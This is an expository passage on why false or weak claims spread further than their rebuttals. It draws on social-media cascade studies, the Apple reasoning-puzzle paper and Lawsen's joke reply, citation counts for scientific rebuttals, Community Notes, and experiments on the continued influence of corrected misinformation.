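On real platforms R can be far below 0.9. *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* (Luo, Hu and Sun, 2026) traced who reposted whom on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, for three topics from 2018 (a talent show, a film and a self-defence case). Each repost led to an average of 0.18 to 0.25 further reposts. Later in the chains, the average settled between 0.57 and 0.75, probably because only the posts that people most wanted to share got that far. Original posts drew many more reposts than reposts did, and these averages imply that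 75% to 82% of all reposts came straight from the original. For tweets about Ebola, *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* puts that share at 91%. A newspaper or a popular account can therefore spread a claim to more people than a long chain of friends can.

### What makes people share a claim

False claims seem to have a higher reproduction number (R) than true ones. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examined claims on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 that six fact-checking organizations had investigated. The study followed about 126,000 cascades, each an original tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and tweeted less, so popular accounts can't explain the gap. After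 adjusting for such differences, the study found that people were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true claim.

In the branching model, falsity adds the most readers when a claim would already spread well. A 70% higher chance of sharing would raise R from 0.5 to 0.85, and total readership from 2 to almost 7 times the first audience. If R started at 0.2, which is closer to the Weibo averages, the same boost would raise total readership only from 1.25 to about 1.5 times.

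Fact-checkers don't pick claims at random, which could have distorted the comparison. To test this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students independently check a separate set of claims that no fact-checking organization had investigated. The students agreed on 90% of 13,240 cascades, and their set showed nearly the same pattern. Removing automated accounts didn't change the pattern either.

Falsehoods in the original study also travelled through longer and more branching chains, mainly because their cascades were bigger. When Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, they compared true and false cascades of the same size, and almost all of the structural differences disappeared. This is what one would expect if true and false claims spread by the same process but falsehoods had a higher R.

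People usually can't tell that a claim is false, but they may share false claims more often partly because those claims are more novel. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the topics of rumours that about 5,000 users had retweeted with the topics of tweets those users could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours were more novel than true ones, and they drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers didn't claim that novelty causes retweets, but it's a plausible explanation, since someone who makes up a claim can always make it surprising.

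Outrage also helps claims spread. McLoughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, analysed more than a million links on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets, and ran two experiments with 1,475 participants. Unreliable sources provoked more outrage than trustworthy ones, and outrage increased the sharing of misinformation at least as much as that of reliable news. People were also more willing to share an outrageous false story without reading it first. The wording of rumours only partly fits this pattern. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion*, another analysis of Twitter rumours, found more words of disgust, fear and surprise in false rumours than in true ones. The false rumours' cascades also lasted longer, about 150 hours on average compared with 72.

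Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million posts by American news organizations and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the opposing political side was associated with 67% higher odds of a share. This correlation comes from party politics, but the AI debate also has opposing camps, and a post that mocks "doomers" or "tech bros" may well be shared more than one that makes the same point politely.

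Simple wording helps too. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) reports on more than 30,000 tests in which the *Washington Post* and the website Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same story. Readers clicked more on headlines with common words and easy grammar. The tests measured clicks, not shares, but someone who skips a headline is unlikely to share the story.

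None of this research was specifically about AI claims, and it covers false factual claims more than bad reasoning. For example, the argument "Experts disagree about the risk, so the risk is small" starts from a true statement, and a fact-checker might rate it true without examining the inference.

### Confidence works until someone checks

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses in a court case. Participants at first found a confident witness more believable than a hesitant one. But when they learned that a witness had made an error, the witness lost more credibility for having been sure about that detail than for having expressed doubt, and the hesitant witness could end up more credible.

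Readers on social media often never learn that a confident claim was wrong. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, ran experiments in which participants received advice from more and less confident advisers. Participants who could see the advisers' records gave low ratings to those who were confident and wrong. But when the records were unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether they were right or not. Participants were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record, which made them less likely to find out that the adviser had been wrong.

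Exposing someone's overconfidence doesn't always turn people against them. In *Is overconfidence a social liability?* (2019), Tenney and colleagues found that, after such exposure, people turned against someone who had expressed their confidence in words, but still preferred someone who had conveyed it only through their manner over someone cautious. A podcast guest can therefore sound certain without saying anything a critic could quote as evidence of overconfidence.

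These experiments measured trust, not sharing, so we can only guess how much confidence raises sharing. False forecasts about AI are especially hard to expose. Someone who declares that superintelligence is impossible, or that it will certainly kill everyone, can benefit from sounding sure for years before events prove them wrong.

### A sentence to assert, days to refute

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call this adage Brandolini's law, but the factor of ten isn't a measurement.

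There is better evidence on how long claims take to check than on how long they take to make. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022) reports that a professional fact-checker can need several hours or even days to assess a single claim. The checker has to work out what the claim means, find sources, judge their reliability and compare them with the claim. The person who made the claim may have done none of this. These figures can't give us a typical ratio of checking time to making time, because fact-checkers choose claims that are worth the trouble and nobody times the people who make them.

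Some claims take more work to refute than others. "No serious AI researcher worries about extinction" takes one counterexample. "AI companies only talk about extinction to attract investment" takes far longer, because a critic has to find out what the companies said, when the money arrived and what else might explain their statements. Vague claims about motives and the distant future take the most work to answer. The answer also tends to spread less than the claim. In *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, a study of French political Twitter around the 2017 election, people shared the average fake story 27.3 times and the average debunk 7.12 times.

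### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a careful-looking study, an essay about it and a joke all reached large audiences within a couple of weeks. The study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), came from Apple and tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

The researchers used four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving N discs takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves, 8 need 255, and 10 need 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and they got 25 attempts at each size.

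The models did well on small puzzles but solved almost none past a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near that point, the models also started to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Even giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning tasks.

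The title of Apple's reasoning paper had no such hedge. Simon Willison, a software developer quoted in Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025), thought the paper "got way more attention than it warranted" because its title appealed to people who already believed that language models were overhyped.

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks since the 1990s, called the paper "pretty devastating". He wrote that a computer program had solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957, so if billion-dollar models couldn't, their chances of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people in every area, "seem truly remote". By his count, more than 150,000 people read the essay. The *Guardian* published an adaptation with a headline about AIs that "break down over puzzles a child can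 do", though Marcus had conceded that many adults make mistakes with eight discs.

By then a result about puzzles had become an argument about the future of AI. Marcus thought that unreliable systems would be hard to make safe, and he didn't want to trust them with global infrastructure. But a reader could easily conclude that nobody needs to worry about losing control of AI that can't solve an eight-disc puzzle. That doesn't follow, because a system that makes a mistake somewhere in 255 moves may still be able to write software, persuade people or plan an attack. Many humans who would make the same mistake can do those things.

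### A joke that people took for a refutation

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He supplied the main idea and ran the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. The reply was a joke, but it looks like an ordinary research paper, and some of it is right.

Its best point is that the Apple researchers tested models on unsolvable versions of a puzzle called River Crossing and counted their answers as failures. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river without any actor being left with someone else's agent. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The researchers dropped these sizes in a revised version of their paper. This did limited damage to their conclusion, because most models were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen also wrote that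 models had scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but gave no example of a model that had recognized one.

The reply's main argument was that the models had reached their output limit, which is measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. The first version of the reply assumed that a model would write out the complete list of moves again at every step. A limit of 64,000 tokens would then stop it at six or seven discs, almost exactly where the collapse began. But commenters pointed out that models write the list only once, at about ten tokens per move, so eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens and even twelve discs fit within the limit. The first version had also stated five tokens per move while its formulas used ten.

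Lawsen corrected these errors and admitted that the collapse comes well before the limit. Yet he kept the conclusion and gave it a new premise, that the models *chose* to stop. There is some evidence for this, since one model stopped and explained that it was trying to keep its answer from getting too long. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, whose critique The Decoder summarized, likewise thought models showed good judgement when they looked for an alternative to writing out thousands of moves. But the Apple team replied that with eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40. Simply stopping early would have left a correct, unfinished list. However, a model that had given up on working carefully might also have made such mistakes, so it is hard to tell whether the models gave up or were unable to solve the puzzle.

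Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and they wrote it with very high accuracy. This suggests that they knew the procedure, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out step by step, which is what the Apple researchers had tested. Lawsen acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a proper statistical test.

The exchange is a small example of Brandolini's law. "The models just ran out of room" takes seconds to write. To answer this and other objections, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest Hanoi puzzles, located the first mistake in each failed attempt, reran one model without randomness in its word choice, and used a second puzzle to repeat the test in which models are given a procedure. One refutation took little effort, though. Anyone who knew that the six-pair River Crossing puzzle was impossible could say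 so in a sentence, and no further experiment could make those results valid.

Many readers missed the joke. The technology site Fudzilla's *Apple’s AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) reported that Lawsen had picked the study apart "with the surgical precision of a tax auditor on speed". Lawsen told his readers afterwards that going viral had been "kind of scary". Kellogg's *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (2025) quotes his recollection of a researcher who explained the confusion by saying that they regularly review conference submissions of about that quality. The reply had a catchy title, a confident tone and a conclusion that many people wanted, and they could share it without checking its formulas.

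### Marcus's defence, and what later models can do

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the reply an "error-ridden joke" and its continued circulation "pathetic". He was right about the errors, but the River Crossing puzzles are still impossible to solve, regardless of why Lawsen wrote about them.

Marcus had already answered the more serious critics in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He accepts that some Hanoi solutions were too long for some models and that the researchers should have dealt with this. His strongest point is that length can't explain failures at eight discs. He also rejects the complaint that the lead author was an intern, which has no bearing on whether the results are correct. Some critics object that models can solve the puzzle with a program. He replies that a maths teacher who sets an integral already knows the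 answer and wants to see whether the student understands it. This is a fair defence of the test but a weaker defence of his forecast, because the AI systems people actually use can write and run programs, and the forecast was about what such systems will become.

Marcus goes further when he asks why anyone would trust a model with military strategy or molecular biology if it can't do "something as basic as Hanoi". This assumes that abilities come in a fixed order, with writing long lists without errors near the bottom. Human abilities don't follow such an order. Marcus says that machines should do better than people here, and for some jobs they must, but a requirement for a good product isn't evidence about what a flawed one can do. His list of objections doesn't mention the impossible River Crossing puzzles.

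Later work suggests that the collapse could come from small errors adding up over many moves. If a model had a 1% chance of making an error on each move, it would finish the puzzle 73% of the time with 5 discs, 28% with 7 discs, 8% with 8 discs and almost never with 10. On a graph, this looks like a sudden loss of the ability to reason, even though only the number of moves has changed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a similar idea by always using ten discs and varying only how many moves models had to write. It shuffled the labels so that models couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy fell on long lists just as it had in Apple's study, and the curve was consistent with a build-up of small random errors.

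A constant error rate probably doesn't fully explain the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but made an error before move 50 with 12, so each move may also be harder in larger puzzles. Switching off the randomness in another model's word choice also didn't prevent the collapse.

In early 2026 models still made mistakes when they had to write out a long procedure by hand, as Marcus had said. His broader claim has held up much less well. In June 2025 he approvingly quoted an engineer's remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems", but by the end of 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

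## Why most readers never see the rebuttal

Lawsen's joke went viral, which rarely happens to a serious rebuttal. Nobody knows how many people who read about Apple's puzzles later read a reply, because readers don't usually leave a record of what they read. But scientists have to cite the work they rely on, so researchers can count citations to compare how much attention a scientific paper and its rebuttal get. They have done this in fisheries science, physics, economics and psychology, but not for claims about AI safety.

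### Rebuttals in scientific journals

In *Do rebuttals affect future science?* (2011), Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn examined seven influential fisheries papers that other scientists had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), later authors cited the seven papers 2,982 times, or about 426 times each, and their 24 rebuttals 323 times, or about 13 times each. The original papers had been out longer, but they also averaged 17 times as many citations per year. The rebuttals didn't slow citations of the originals.

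Seven papers from one field is a small sample, and Hilborn had written three of the rebuttals to one of them. His involvement may have influenced which papers the team chose, but it doesn't change the counts.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected more than 3,000 critical letters from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and several physics journals. Critical letters are short articles that journals publish specifically to criticize an earlier paper. Editors or reviewers usually vet them, and these journals have many readers, so these letters should be more likely than most formal criticism to affect how researchers treat a paper.

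Critics tend to choose famous papers, so Chen and colleagues matched each criticized paper with one that had received no letter but came from the same journal and field, had appeared at about the same time, and had about as many citations when the letter came out. They then divided each paper's citations three years after the letter by its citations when the letter came out. In *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review Letters*, this ratio didn't differ significantly between criticized papers and their matches. In a group of more specialized physics journals, it was slightly higher for criticized papers, but the difference was small enough to be noise.

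The matching could hide a real effect. If critics pick provocative papers that are about to become popular, those papers would have outgrown their matches without the letter, so a letter that slowed their growth would seem to have done nothing. Early criticism may work better. In three of the journals, papers that received a letter in the year they came out grew less than expected, though Chen and colleagues aren't sure whether this effect is real.

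The letters got little attention. In the first few years, only about 10% of the work citing a criticized paper from the general journals also cited the letter. For the physics journals it was about 15%, and both shares later fell. The letters also got considerably fewer tweets and news mentions than the papers. Chen and colleagues think most people who cited the papers had never seen the letters. People in fields further from the criticized paper's topic were more likely to cite it without the letter. If the same is true of AI, an economist or a journalist who borrows a claim from an AI paper is less likely than an AI researcher to know that someone has refuted it.

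Economists neglect criticism in much the same way. *Is economics self-correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2025) examines 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020, most of which rechecked the results of an earlier paper in the journal. Other authors cited the average comment seven times a year and the average original 74 times. When calculated separately for each pair, the ratio of the comment's citations to the original's averaged 14%. Most of the originals had more citations per year after the comment than before.

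Low visibility can't be the whole explanation. The journal sends each comment to the original author for review, so the people with the most reason to mention it know that it exists. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found that 68 of the original authors cited their own criticized papers again, in a total of 190 later papers. Only 22 of those later papers also cited the comment. The authors may have thought the comment was wrong or preferred not to draw attention to it.

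### Retractions and failed replications have larger effects

Ankel-Peters and colleagues conclude that economics does not correct itself, but their data contain weak evidence that it sometimes does. Of the 40 papers with enough years of records, 23 had a significant break in their citation trend after the comment, although only five went into a significant decline. The evidence is weak because citations of most papers eventually level off, with or without criticism.

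The evidence from psychology is clearer. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers whose results other researchers had failed to reproduce. They estimated that a published failed replication was associated with an average fall of 14% in the original paper's citations over 14 years, and the fall grew over time.

The effect is larger still when a journal retracts, or formally withdraws, a paper. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of others. The retracted papers fell from about five citations a year each to two, while the others rose from four to five. After retraction, researchers cited the papers about 60% less than the comparison group, but they did not stop citing them.

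A 2026 study found that retractions and other warnings had hardly any effect on how often papers were cited. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes how Hugo Studd and three colleagues followed 172 papers on clinical trials, all by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and put some other warning on 79. Citations of the papers with and without warnings rose and fell in much the same way.

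Delay probably explains much of this. The warnings appeared on average five years after publication, and citations peaked after 45 to 65 months, so warnings often arrived when citations were about to fall anyway. Studd and colleagues suggest that by then the trials had become embedded in the literature. They expect the same result elsewhere because the papers appeared in 65 journals. Jodi Schneider, who studies the quality of scientific information, is less convinced, and Kühberger and colleagues' much larger sample is a good reason to share her doubts.

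Many flawed papers never get a warning. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* lists 243 problematic articles about a type of bleeding around the brain. By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of them and retracted 19.

A retraction notice normally appears on the paper itself, while a critical letter is a separate article that readers have to find. This may be why retractions have the larger effect. But journals also retract papers for worse faults than most letters describe, so we can't tell from citation counts how much of the difference comes from visibility.

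### A citation is not a belief

People can cite a paper without believing its main claim, or without having read it. One of the disputed fisheries papers projected that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 later papers that cited the fisheries paper and found that only 11% referred to this projection. The rest cited it for something else, so their citations don't show that anyone still believed the projection after critics attacked it.

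Another objection came from a reader of The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, who said that when a good rebuttal discredits a paper, scientists in their field stop citing both. That would explain why rebuttals have so few citations, but it would also make citations of the original papers fall, and neither Banobi's team nor Chen's found such a drop.

How authors describe the original paper is better evidence than how often they cite it. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that Banobi and colleagues classed only 5% of the nearly 3,000 citations as critical. Authors who cited no rebuttal accepted the original uncritically, while those who cited one were generally neutral about it. Some cited a rebuttal as if it supported the paper it was rebutting. Knowing about a rebuttal may make people more cautious, though cautious people may also be more likely to look for one.

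Even people who receive a correction directly may not act on it. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues found 88 medical reviews and guidelines that had used retracted trials. They judged that removing those trials would probably change the findings of 45. For 86 of the publications, they then emailed authors up to three times, randomly varying how many people they contacted. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, but it didn't lead to more corrections. After a year, only nine publications had a correction.

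Those authors would have had to admit in public that their own work relied on bad evidence, which is harder than quietly changing one's mind about something read online. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary readers respond, but it shows that getting rebuttals to people more reliably won't solve the whole problem.

### Few places to publish a refutation in machine learning

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences. A journal can retract a paper or print a correction, but the largest machine learning conferences leave both to the paper's authors. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that these conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where criticism would be peer reviewed and carry the same prestige as new research.

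Critics have only poor options for publishing a rebuttal. One researcher noticed that the inventors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard method, but reported this only on Twitter because they thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Another critic published a rebuttal in *Distill*, a respected but little-known online journal, and it got 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized. Critics can also write blog posts, as many did about Apple's puzzles. But no independent expert checks a blog post before it is published, and the side with more followers may win even if it is wrong.

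One of the proposal's examples, "model collapse", matters for debates about AI safety. A paper in *Nature* and several others predicted that AI models would get rapidly worse as they trained on text and images produced by earlier models. A reader could easily conclude that AI progress will stop on its own, so we needn't worry about much more capable systems. Critics, including some of Schaeffer's co-authors, replied that the experiments had trained each new model only on the previous model's output. They compared this to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 only on GPT-4's output. When the critics kept real data in the training set, the models got little or no worse.

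The mistake was in an implicit premise about how companies will train their models, so nobody had to show that the original experiments were wrong. Machine learning already has some outlets for checking published work, including a reproducibility challenge that began in 2018. These mostly test whether other people can get the same results, so a paper with sound results and an unrealistic assumption would pass.

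Sceptics of the new track can point out that conferences already accept important critiques. One that cast doubt on years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) even won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of a paper they never cared about, and occasionally have ties to the criticised work. The track might also encourage nitpicking and feuds, so the group would require critics to address a paper's central claims and would let its authors respond.

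Refutations can also be wrong. The critics of one method for making AI systems more robust revised their claims after finding errors in their own experiments.

Much of the case for the track rests on anecdotes, as its proposers acknowledge, and some of these come from their own disputes. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that prestige won't be enough, because even when a letter in *Nature* or *Science* criticizes a paper, most people who cite the paper don't mention the letter. The plan to link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes is more promising, because readers wouldn't have to search for the critique.

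The track would also give researchers a reason to write critiques. In the 1980s, comments made up more than 10% of what the *American Economic Review* published, but their share has since fallen to 2–3%. Orley Ashenfelter, a former editor, told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that he believes comments count for less than other publications when universities decide who gets a permanent job.

### Community Notes put the correction under the claim

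Social media companies can show a correction to everyone who sees a claim. X, formerly Twitter, does this with Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X doesn't simply publish the notes with the best average rating, because the larger political camp could then push through notes that only its own members agree with. Instead, its algorithm looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with one another. In simplified form, it explains each rating like this:

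rating = rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all of these from the pattern of ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. X shows a note to the public if its helpfulness score is high enough.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. For simplicity, assume everyone's generosity is 0.

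| Note | Large camp's average rating | Small camp's average rating | Overall average | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Broadly acceptable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the one-sided note, helpfulness plus viewpoint must equal 1 and helpfulness minus viewpoint must equal 0, so both are 0.5. The other note has a lower average rating but is more likely to appear because its support doesn't depend on viewpoint.

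Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated how much a public note reduces sharing. For each post with a note, they combined similar posts without one into a comparison that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. After that point, posts with notes got 46.1% fewer reposts than the comparison predicted. Over a post's whole life, including the time before the note appeared, the reduction was only 11.6%.

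A note prevents 46.1% of the reposts that would otherwise come after it, but only 11.6% of the total, because most reposts happen before it appears. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the reposts (11.6 divided by 46.1) were still to come when the note appeared. An equally effective note that appeared with half of the reposts still to come would have reduced the total by about 23%. ISD, a research organization that studies online extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a public note.

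Delay may also explain why studies of Community Notes seem to contradict each other. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found an even larger effect than Slaughter and colleagues did. Updated figures from the University of Giessen, under the same title, put the reduction at 61.2%, based on about 237,000 posts and their reposts. Yet *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* reports no evidence that introducing the system significantly reduced likes and retweets of misleading posts. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls the contrast curious because the same research team produced both results. Both can be true, since a note can greatly reduce sharing once it appears and still make little difference overall if most of the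 sharing has already happened.

Notes also lead some people to delete their posts. In a study that the University of Rochester describes, authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with a private note. Deleting a post stops it from spreading further, but people who have already read it can no longer go back to it and find the note.

Community Notes are probably better at correcting facts about AI than at correcting bad reasoning. Volunteers from different camps could agree to add a note that the "half of AI researchers" figure came from about 160 people. They would find it harder to agree on a note about why earlier false alarms don't show that AI is safe, because readers who think AI is safe may see it as an attack on their view. ISD found this problem in politics, where accurate, well-sourced notes often went unpublished. About half of the notes in its sample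 of roughly 27,000 posts were about lighter subjects such as culture and lifestyle.

Automation might make notes more common. X began accepting notes from AI systems in 2025, and *AI Writers on Community Notes* (R Street Institute, 2026) evaluates their first seven months. It found that volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI-written note that succeeded, compared with 908 for every successful human-written one. The same volunteer effort could therefore get about three times as many notes published, though these figures don't measure how quickly the notes appear.

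### Multiplying reach by strength

A note of two sentences will usually persuade its readers less than a thorough rebuttal would. But a rebuttal's overall effect also depends on how many of the people who saw the claim read it:

average fall in belief = share of the claim's audience that reads the rebuttal × average fall among those who read it

The table is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that people rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100.

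| Rebuttal | Share of the claim's audience that reads it | Fall among those readers | Average fall across the whole audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10% | 20 points | 2 points |
| Short | 30% | 10 points | 3 points |

The short rebuttal persuades more people overall, even though it is half as persuasive to each reader. The long one would have to reach 15% of the audience to match it.

A rebuttal's reach is the share of the claim's audience that reads it. A rebuttal with 100,000 readers has changed few minds if most of them follow the critic and never believed the claim. Critics can easily overestimate their reach because they see how many people read the rebuttal but not how many of those people had seen the claim.

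The formula also gives every reader equal weight. A long rebuttal that convinces a legislator's adviser, or a journalist who was about to repeat the claim, may do more good than its small readership suggests.

Critics can publish both a long and a short version. Suppose 10% of the audience reads the long version and another 20% reads only the short one. The average fall is then 10% × 20 + 20% × 10, or 4 points, which is more than either version achieves alone. Writing both takes little extra work, because a critic has to do most of the long version's research anyway to be sure the short one is right. Lawsen's short reply to Apple's study was popular, but he hadn't checked it carefully enough.

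## Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

Even if everyone who saw a false claim also read a good rebuttal, the claim would still influence many of them. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments on corrections, which tell people that something they were told is false. Corrections are simpler than most rebuttals because they don't have to explain why an argument fails.

### The warehouse fire

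The best-known experiments on the continued influence effect are about an invented fire. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, reported a series of them, and a conference paper from the year before, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), gives detailed figures for two. In the first of those two, 61 students at the University of Michigan read 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. For one group, the story went like this:

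1. A fire breaks out, and the fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet.
2. A police investigator reports that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders.
3. Firefighters describe thick, oily smoke and several explosions, and two of them go to hospital after breathing toxic fumes.
4. The same investigator reports that the closet had actually been empty.
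5. The warehouse turns out to have held paper, envelopes, school supplies and photocopiers.

The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and then answered questions. Some questions were about facts in the messages, and others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. A second group read the same story without the correction. A third group read that the closet was empty from the start and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders.

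| What the students read | Average number of inferences that fit the paint-and-gas story |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 3.88 |
| Paint and gas in the closet, then a correction | 3.40 |
| Paint and gas only in the shop across the street | 1.13 |

The correction made no statistically significant difference, although 80% of the students who received it could recall it. Yet when the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas. People can reject a claim when asked about it and still use it to explain something else.

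In the third group, 80% of students could say what the shop sold, but they rarely used it in their answers. Remembering the paint and gas was therefore not enough to influence what students wrote. These materials influenced students when the materials could have caused the fire.

The correction worked better in a more recent version of the experiment. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, gave the 1994 materials to 78 Americans online. Those who read a correction referred to the paint and gas significantly less often than those who didn't. But every group had read the false claim, so the experiment can't show how much of the claim's influence remained.

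### The correction effect and the persistence effect

Researchers need two comparisons to describe what a correction does. Take the false story about the rogue military drone. Suppose that three groups rate their belief in the story from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

| Group | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Never heard the story | 10 |
| Heard the story | 60 |
| Heard the story and a correction | 30 |

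The correction effect is how much belief falls after a correction, here 60 − 30 = 30 points. The persistence effect is how much higher belief remains than if the reader had never seen the claim, here 30 − 10 = 20 points. The correction therefore removed 30 of the 50 points that the claim added.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide such differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The result is the effect size d. If the standard deviation here were 25 points, the correction effect would be d = 1.2 and the persistence effect d = 0.8.

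In the warehouse experiment, the correction reduced the average number of inferences by only about half an inference, from 3.88 to 3.40. If the third group, which averaged 1.13, is the baseline, the corrected group still made over two more inferences than it would have without the claim.

### A gap in the story

Johnson and Seifert argue that the correction leaves a gap. Paint and gas would explain the oily smoke, the explosions and the fumes, while envelopes and photocopiers explain them badly. Students who give up the paint and gas have no good explanation for the fire, so many keep using a cause they know is doubtful.

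If this is right, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause. The second experiment in the 1993 paper had 81 students. Some of those who read the correction also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which suggested arson. They made an average of 2.60 inferences that fit the paint-and-gas story, compared with 4.14 for students who read only the correction and 4.32 for those who read no correction. Students who read about the arson but never about the paint and gas made 2.10.

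Students who were given arson as an alternative cause still mentioned the paint and gas directly 3.25 times on average, nearly as often as those given a plain correction (3.71). In Connor Desai and Reimers's experiment, both kinds of correction worked, but the groups were too small to tell whether including an alternative cause worked better.

Johnson and Seifert found that students relied on a false claim just as much when it was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later. This is evidence against an older explanation, that people draw conclusions from a claim before the correction arrives and then fail to revise them all. If that were the reason, an immediate correction should work much better, because people would have had less time to draw conclusions.

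### Failing to remember the correction

Another explanation is that people store both the claim and the correction in memory but recall the claim more easily. When they fail to recall the correction, they reason as if they had never read it. As support, Swire-Thompson (2022) cites an experiment by Wahlheim and colleagues in which people believed false claims less when they remembered the corrections. That is only a correlation, and careful readers may be more likely both to remember a correction and to accept it.

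Forgetting the correction can't easily explain the results of the arson experiment. Students who also learned about the arson relied less on the false claim than those who received only a correction, but fewer of them could recall the correction (75% compared with 95%). However, someone may recall a correction when asked about it and still not think of it when explaining an explosion.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the two explanations against each other. The 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish, that a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water, and later that there was no evidence against the company. The accusation and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger. Half of the participants learned how credible each source was just before reading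 its statement, and the other half learned it afterwards, but still long before the final questions.

The sources' credibility mattered only to the half of participants who knew it beforehand. If people judged the claim by weighing their memories at the end, it should have mattered to both halves. For those who knew it beforehand, a credible accuser strengthened the claim's lasting influence, and a credible source for the retraction weakened it by a similar amount. Right after the retraction, the researchers had also asked all participants how they understood the events. The more their understanding still relied on the accusation, the more they agreed with it later.

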